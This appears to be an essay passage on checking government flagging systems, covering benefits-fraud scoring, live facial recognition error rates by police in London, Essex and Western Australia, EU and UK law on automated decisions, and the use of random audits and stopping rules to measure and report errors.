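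People also need to see the evidence against them. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant, details of the facial recognition search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates, any changes to the original image and the list of other candidates. Defendants can ask for these details only if they know about the search.

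Agencies' concern that fraudsters would use this information to avoid detection is a fair reason to keep the threshold and the exact weights secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the facts of a person's own case. A claimant who learns that two earnings figures differ can explain the difference without learning how large it must be to trigger a flag.

Whoever hears the appeal should be new to the case and have the power to overturn the decision. They should ask whether the evidence proves the debt or offence, not just whether the software followed its rules. Robodebt's software calculated false debts while following its rules.

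Even a perfect appeal system helps only the people who use it. In the earlier example where officials agree with 95% of the flags, 45,750 honest people remain under suspicion. If 10% of them appeal and all of them win, 41,175 are still under suspicion. An agency that loses an appeal should therefore look for everyone else it flagged for the same reason. Australia's department did not do this when the tribunal cancelled Robodebt debts.

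Penalties should normally wait until the appeal is over. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments, because an eligible person may have nothing to live on while waiting. Suppose an office flags 100 people who each receive £100 a week, the PPV is 25% and an appeal takes six weeks. If the office keeps paying, £15,000 goes to people who aren't entitled to it, and it can try to recover that money later. If it stops paying, honest people go without £45,000. At a PPV of 90%, the figures would be £54,000 and £6,000, so the case for waiting would depend more on how badly the honest people would suffer.

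When someone wins an appeal, the agency should also clear their name everywhere the flag has gone. A false fraud flag may have reached a watch list, a debt collector, another agency and the training data for the next version of the model. If the agency corrects only the original file, any of the others can lead to a new investigation, so it needs to record where it sends each flag. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

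### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The regulation has applied since May 2018 and covers simple rules as well as machine learning. Separate EU rules cover criminal investigations by the police.

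Having an official sign every decision may not be enough for an agency to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculated her credit score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that officials almost always follow, but a flag that only leads officials to check existing records probably affects the person too little to count. In a 2025 case about the company Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach the result.

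Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22 with a rule that allows more automated decisions but keeps the rights to human intervention and challenge. The new rule treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for high-risk systems, which include many used for benefits, policing and biometric identification. Article 14 requires designs that let the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also generally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

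For remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If "separately" means that neither knows the other's answer, the share of false matches that get through could be closer to 16% than 40%. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where the requirement is considered disproportionate, and false matches can do the most harm in policing and border control. Article 26 also forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a retrospective face search.

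These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits and policing will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a general duty to train staff. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

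Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly harms them. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but this right covers only listed high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027, so it may be of little use before then. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a European Robodebt would probably fall outside it, and its victims would have to rely on the GDPR.

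### Green's case against oversight rules

Laws that require human review may make bad systems easier to adopt. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, and others required human discretion or "meaningful" review. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The rules give governments a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies blame low-level staff for the errors.

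Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to give evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. The proposal keeps human reviewers and doesn't ban all such software, but Green argues that adding a reviewer does not make software acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights.

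The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that besides catching errors, a human reviewer can give reasons, treat people with dignity and take responsibility. They argue that the law should specify which of these jobs the reviewer has and design the whole process around it. These other purposes are a good reason to keep a human in an appeal, where a claimant wants someone to listen, but they don't help a claimant whose reviewer has seven minutes and no power to clear anyone.

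The evidence on whether reviewers catch errors is also less bleak than Green suggests. The Allegheny County workers corrected some of the software's mistakes because they had other records and long experience. Most of the discouraging experiments showed people the machine's answer first and gave them little else to go on, so they don't show how well reviewers would do with independent evidence and enough time. Green's proposal would still allow an agency to proceed if it tested its review and found that it worked.

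Institutional oversight can fail too. Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a misleading proposal. Public review of a written justification would have let outside lawyers and welfare groups object, but only if the document had described the scheme honestly. Evidence from planted test cases would be harder to misstate than a general assurance that officials make the final decision. For example, before Toeslagen sent its first flagged application to staff in 2013, it could have tested how often they cleared an honest parent when they didn't know why the software had chosen the case.

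## Reporting errors and deciding when to stop

Once a flagging system is running, the agency can count its errors instead of estimating them. Live facial recognition has some of the most detailed public counts, because officers who stop a passer-by usually find out within minutes whether the alert was right. But police can use the same count to report error rates that differ by a factor of thousands, depending on what they divide it by.

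### Dividing by faces or by alerts

At the end of October 2026, police in Western Australia finished a five-month trial in which cameras on or near marked police vehicles scanned 1,380,882 faces. Nine alerts were wrong, and the police divided nine by the number of faces scanned to get an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes this calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). The system raised 292 alerts, so 3.08% of them were wrong.

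The table shows both calculations for three police forces. The figures for London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) cover September 2024 to September 2025. Those for British Transport Police come from a 2026 trial at London railway stations.

| | Metropolitan Police | Western Australia | British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | 1,380,882 | Over 500,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 | 1 |
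| False alerts | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.00065% | 0.0002% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.48% | 3.08% | 100% |

False alerts can be reported as a share of faces scanned, which measures how likely the cameras are to flag a passer-by by mistake, or as a share of alerts, which measures how likely it is that an officer has stopped the wrong person. British Transport Police had the best result of the three by the first measure, although its cameras found nobody. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial cost about £320,000.

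Per million faces, the Met's cameras raised about 3 false alerts and 657 correct ones, while Western Australia's raised about 7 false alerts and 205 correct ones. Western Australia's alerts were less reliable partly because its system raised more false alerts per face, but more because it found fewer people on the watchlist.

British police have a national limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Under this limit, the Met could have raised 3,147 false alerts that year alongside its 2,067 correct ones, giving a PPV of 40%. A limit on the share of alerts that are false would protect people much better.

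### Intervals for rare errors

With the same software, the Met might by chance have had six or fifteen errors in the year instead of ten. The 95% confidence interval for its long-run average is 4.8 to 18.4 errors a year. Dividing by 2,077 alerts gives an interval of about 0.2% to 0.9% for the share of alerts that are false. For Western Australia the interval is about 1.4% to 5.8%. The two don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. British Transport Police had only one alert, so its interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

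A claim of zero errors is hard to judge without the number of alerts. Tim Morgan, a chief superintendent in South Wales, told Computer Weekly that there had been "no false alerts for several years". If there were only 300 alerts in that time, the true rate of false alerts could still be 1%.

### How London's false alerts fell

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's early trials and reported in 2019 that they could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct. The Met preferred to divide its errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%.

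According to deployment records reported by the South East Londoner, 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The Met used the cameras only three times in 2020, so the first figure could represent as few as seven false alerts out of eight. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the 2020 rate would start at 47%, far above the 2025 rate, so the improvement is real.

Over those years, the Met's supplier, NEC, updated its software, and in 2022 the National Physical Laboratory tested it to help the police choose a threshold. The Met also began using longer watchlists, which add false matches but also include more wanted people to find. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 231 deployments in 2025. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the cameras, notes that it never made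 a business case for them.

The fall has since levelled off. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026. In total, the deployments scanned about 4.65 million faces and produced 2,878 alerts, of which 17 (0.59%, interval 0.3% to 0.9%) were confirmed false. The Met had raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.64, which should have reduced false alerts, but the counts are too small to show whether it did.

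The Met has also tried cameras fixed to lampposts in Croydon, in south London, and reported one false alert in almost half a million scans. It did not release the full evaluation. It told Statewatch, for *England* (2026), that the pilot would feature in its next annual report, due around October 2026.

### What the counts leave out

Officers don't manage to check everyone the cameras flag. The Met's record for 2026 has separate columns for unconfirmed true alerts and unconfirmed false alerts, with about 50 in the first and none in the second. If all of these were false, the share of false alerts would be 2.3% instead of 0.59%. About a dozen more alerts appear in the totals but in none of the columns. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.59%, but a report should give the whole range.

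A correct alert can also lead police to stop someone they don't want to arrest. Garbett found that in 2025 the cameras led to 1,130 arrests, while police stopped another 925 people but took no further action. Most of the 925 were on the watchlist, which includes people who must obey court orders, and many had presumably obeyed them. Such checks sometimes find an offence. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) describes Oghenekaro Adeda, whom a court had banned from hiding his internet history. After an alert in Lewisham, officers found that he was using a private browser, and he received a 20-month sentence. The Met should report separately how many people it flagged for arrest and how many it only wanted to check.

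The harm from a stop varies too. Of the ten people whom the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in 2024–25, officers never stopped four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But in February 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology in court, and the Met announced its victory in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The Mayor of London told Garbett that police don't have to record such stops, so no one can add up how long innocent people were held.

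The largest gap concerns the wanted people whom the cameras miss. University of Cambridge researchers measured this in Essex by sending 188 actors past cameras in use on the street. The system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the same company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The Met uses different software, but if it also recognised only half of the listed people who passed its cameras, it missed about 2,000 in 2024–25. If it recognised 89%, it missed about 250.

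### Whether chance explains eight out of ten

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on how many of the ten we would expect to be Black if the software treated everyone alike.

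| Expected Black share of false alerts | Chance of eight or more in ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (share of London's population) | 0.0004% |
| 35% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

London's population is the wrong comparison because the cameras don't scan a random sample of Londoners. Garbett reports that the Met uses them disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-race residents than average.

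The watchlist's ethnic makeup also matters, because the software mostly confuses people of the same ethnic group. Suppose the passers-by are 35% Black, 35% white, 20% Asian and 10% from other groups, while the watchlist is 45% Black, 35% white, 12% Asian and 8% other. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives the relative number of same-group pairs, and about half of those pairs would be Black. About half of the false alerts would therefore involve Black people even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, and a sample in which eight out of ten did so could be due to chance.

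But ten false alerts are also too few to show that the software is fair. If the expected share were 50% and the true share 70%, a sample of ten would reveal the difference only about 15% of the time. To settle the question, the Met would need the ethnic make-up of each watchlist, an estimate of who walked past, and several more years of false alerts. The cameras delete the faces of people they don't flag, but observers could count a sample of the crowd.

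A controlled test avoids some of these problems because the researchers know who took part. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system misidentified six people in the Cambridge test. Four of them were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If the software had been equally likely to misidentify any participant, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence from so few errors, though it concerns Essex's software rather than the Met's.

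Even if the watchlist fully explained London's figures, innocent Black passers-by would still face more false alerts. The remedy would then be a shorter watchlist or different locations instead of new software.

### Finding missed cases with a random audit sample

Benefits offices often report how much fraud they have confirmed. Suppose the office in the earlier examples confirms 16,000 frauds among a million claimants. It may have caught 80% of 20,000 fraudsters or 16% of 100,000, and it can't tell which from the confirmed cases alone.

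The number can even rise while the system gets worse for honest people. If the office lowered its threshold until the false positive rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the bell curves used earlier would give about 17,700 correct flags. The office could then report finding 11% more fraud without mentioning that it had also flagged another 49,000 honest claimants.

A random audit sample fills the gap. The office could check 1,000 randomly chosen flagged claims and 2,000 that the software had not flagged:

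| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 65,000 | 935,000 |
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds found | 246 | 9 |
| Estimated frauds in all claims | 16,000 | 4,200 |
| 95% interval | 14,300–17,700 | 1,900–8,000 |

Adding the two estimates gives about 20,200 frauds, a base rate of 2%. The software flagged 16,000 of them, so its sensitivity is about 79%. The check of unflagged claims found only nine frauds, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Checking 8,000 unflagged claims instead of 2,000 would roughly halve that range.

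Investigators shouldn't know which claims the software flagged. If they look harder at those claims, they will find a larger share of the fraud there than in the other claims and overestimate the software's sensitivity.

Police can't audit passers-by this way without stopping and identifying people nobody suspects. They can instead add volunteers to the watchlist, as the Cambridge researchers did, and measure what share of them the cameras find. Dividing the number of correct alerts by that share gives a rough estimate of how many wanted people walked past.

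### A model error report

An annual report for the benefits office might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 65,000 |
| Dismissed by reviewers | 15,000 (an override rate of 23%) |
| Investigated | 50,000 |
| Confirmed as fraud | 14,000 |
| Cleared | 30,000 |
| Unresolved at the end of the year | 6,000 |
| Fraud among dismissed flags | About 600 (20 found in a random 500) |
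| PPV of the software's flags | 22% to 32% |
| Fraud that the software did not flag | About 4,200 (1,900 to 8,000) |
| Cleared per 1,000 people screened | 37 aged under 35, 27 aged 35 or over |
| Payments suspended for people later cleared | 5,000 people, with a median of 19 days to restore payment and over 60 days for the slowest tenth |
| Threshold | Lowered on 1 June, after which flags rose from 4,600 to 6,000 a month |

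The range for the PPV comes mostly from the unresolved cases. The low end assumes that all 6,000 people in them are honest, and the high end assumes that all are fraudsters. If the office counted only finished investigations, it would report a PPV of 32%, the highest figure in the range, and leaving cases open would improve its statistics.

The report should state what "confirmed" means. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a check could count as a success because of a missing signature. The report should also name the software and its version. Essex Police once promised to set its threshold at "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from a test of the Met's software, which a different company makes.

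The figures by age show that younger claimants were more often investigated and then cleared, but not why. The two age groups may have different base rates, so the office should also publish the confirmed cases by age.

### When to pause

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024. Essex Police (2026) lists among its evidence an internal assessment after a single false alert that October. The force also commissioned the Cambridge study, which found that its cameras were significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than others. This is a different problem from false alerts, because the people recognised were on the list, but it means that white people on it are more likely to be missed.

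Essex stopped using the cameras after receiving the results. Its last deployment was on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, mentioned it.

Pausing was the right decision, and few agencies in this history have stopped a system so early. The reasons for restarting were weaker. A second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, also found that the software recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The force's ethics committee advised it not to favour either study. Essex then concluded that a threshold of 55 was fair, though the Cambridge researchers had found the difference at that setting. The software's supplier said it had since reduced the disparity. The force also found no disparity in the outcomes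 of its earlier alerts, but those records don't include the people the cameras missed.

The police's chief scientific adviser considered a lower threshold of 51 and judged that finding 1.7% more people was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alerts. Essex's document doesn't give the denominator for the 0.23%. The change would add 2,300 false alerts per million faces if the figure is a share of faces scanned, or about two per 1,000 alerts if it is a share of alerts.

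Essex's account describes a decision made after the results came in. An agency can instead set a stopping rule before it starts, when nobody has a result to defend. Suppose a police force promises that no more than 1% of its alerts will be false, and agrees to pause if at least ten of the first 500 are. If the true rate of false alerts is 1%, it will pause needlessly about 3% of the time. It will pause about half the time if the true rate is 2%, and 93% of the time if the rate is 3%. Western Australia had nine false alerts out of 292. If the true rate were 1%, nine or more would occur about 0.3% of the time.

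A counting rule suits minor errors. For severe ones, such as a wrongful arrest or a family losing its home, the agency should pause the system after the first case and find out whether other cases have happened for the same reason.

It also needs a rule for a system that rarely makes mistakes but finds nothing. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported in June that British Transport Police had scanned 330,000 faces without a correct alert. At the Met's rate, there would have been about 217. The trial continued to over 500,000 faces, still without a correct alert. Even if listed people had triggered alerts at one-hundredth of the Met's rate, a trial of that size would have produced no correct alerts only about 4% of the time. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were there, or the cameras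 failed to recognise them. Sending volunteers past the cameras would have shown which. Instead, British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announced that the force would extend the trial to Underground stations. A different location may work better, but the trial cannot fail if the force can always move it after finding nothing.

The rule should also say who can order a restart and on what evidence. In Amsterdam, an elected official ended the Smart Check pilot when the city could not say with confidence that the model was fair. A team that decides whether its own system has passed will be tempted to keep trying tests until the system passes one.

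### Registers, audits and the planned British law

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's register, which lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. They looked closely at Avola, a rule-based tool without machine learning that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Its entry describes the tool's data, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and how to complain.

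Eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices used the entry to map how the system works. They identified dangers that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful refusals, worsening performance and decisions that people could not contest. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors had earlier found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. Earlier research cited in the study found that registers still help inside an agency, because staff filling them in have to list their systems and consider the risks. An entry with the numbers in the model report would also help journalists and ombudsmen.

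Incident registers depend on someone noticing an error. The AI-generated summary in one register entry, OECD's *Essex Police Suspends Live Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias* (2026), says the system "disproportionately identified Black individuals". A reader could easily take this to mean false alerts, although the study's main finding was about correct alerts.

The ICO audits how British police handle personal data. It has made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. Essex received a "reasonable" level of assurance even though its cameras were switched off over possible bias, because the audit examined data protection and did not measure how often the software was wrong. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO says all forces should routinely test for bias, including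 bias from the choice of watchlist. Essex doesn't routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists, which makes that kind of bias hard to find.

No British law deals specifically with live facial recognition yet. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, describes a planned law that would give police and some other public bodies specific powers and obligations. The law would also create an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also plans a public register of the AI that police use and the steps they took to check its reliability.

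An enforcement body could do more than the ICO's recommendations if it required all forces to count errors the same way, commissioned its own tests and could order a pause. But the law concerns biometrics and similar technologies, so it probably won't help a benefits claimant flagged by a fraud model.

### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Audits cost money, but they can add little to a large agency's workload. The benefits office already investigates most flagged claims, so the main extra work is checking the sample of 2,000 unflagged claims. At two hours each, that takes 4,000 hours, compared with 100,000 hours for the office's 50,000 investigations. The burden is heavier for a small council with 5,000 claimants, which would have to check 40% of them to get a sample of the same size. Councils that use the same software on similar populations could share the work by combining their samples.

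The cost of an audit should also be compared with the cost of the system, but agencies don't always know what their systems cost. The Mayor of London told Garbett that the Met doesn't collate the costs of live facial recognition because it uses the cameras as part of wider operations.

Published targets can tempt agencies to game them. A police force judged only on its share of false alerts could raise the threshold and find fewer wanted people, or count every unconfirmed alert as true. A benefits office could leave doubtful cases open. Reporting sensitivity and unresolved cases alongside the PPV makes these tricks visible. An outside auditor should choose the random sample. Agencies may still find ways around the rules, as happens with financial accounts, but that isn't a reason to abandon reporting.

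Fraudsters can't do much with the total number of flags or the share that were wrong, though agencies may also object that publishing such figures helps fraud. An agency can publish the date of a threshold change and its effect on the number of flags while showing the threshold only to auditors. It can also combine small groups so that nobody can identify a claimant from the figures.

The Met keeps the names on its watchlists secret but publishes the size of each list, the threshold and the outcome of the alerts for every deployment. These records let outsiders correct mistakes in either direction. For example, Statewatch reported that 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026, but the Met's records show 50 arrests by 16 January.
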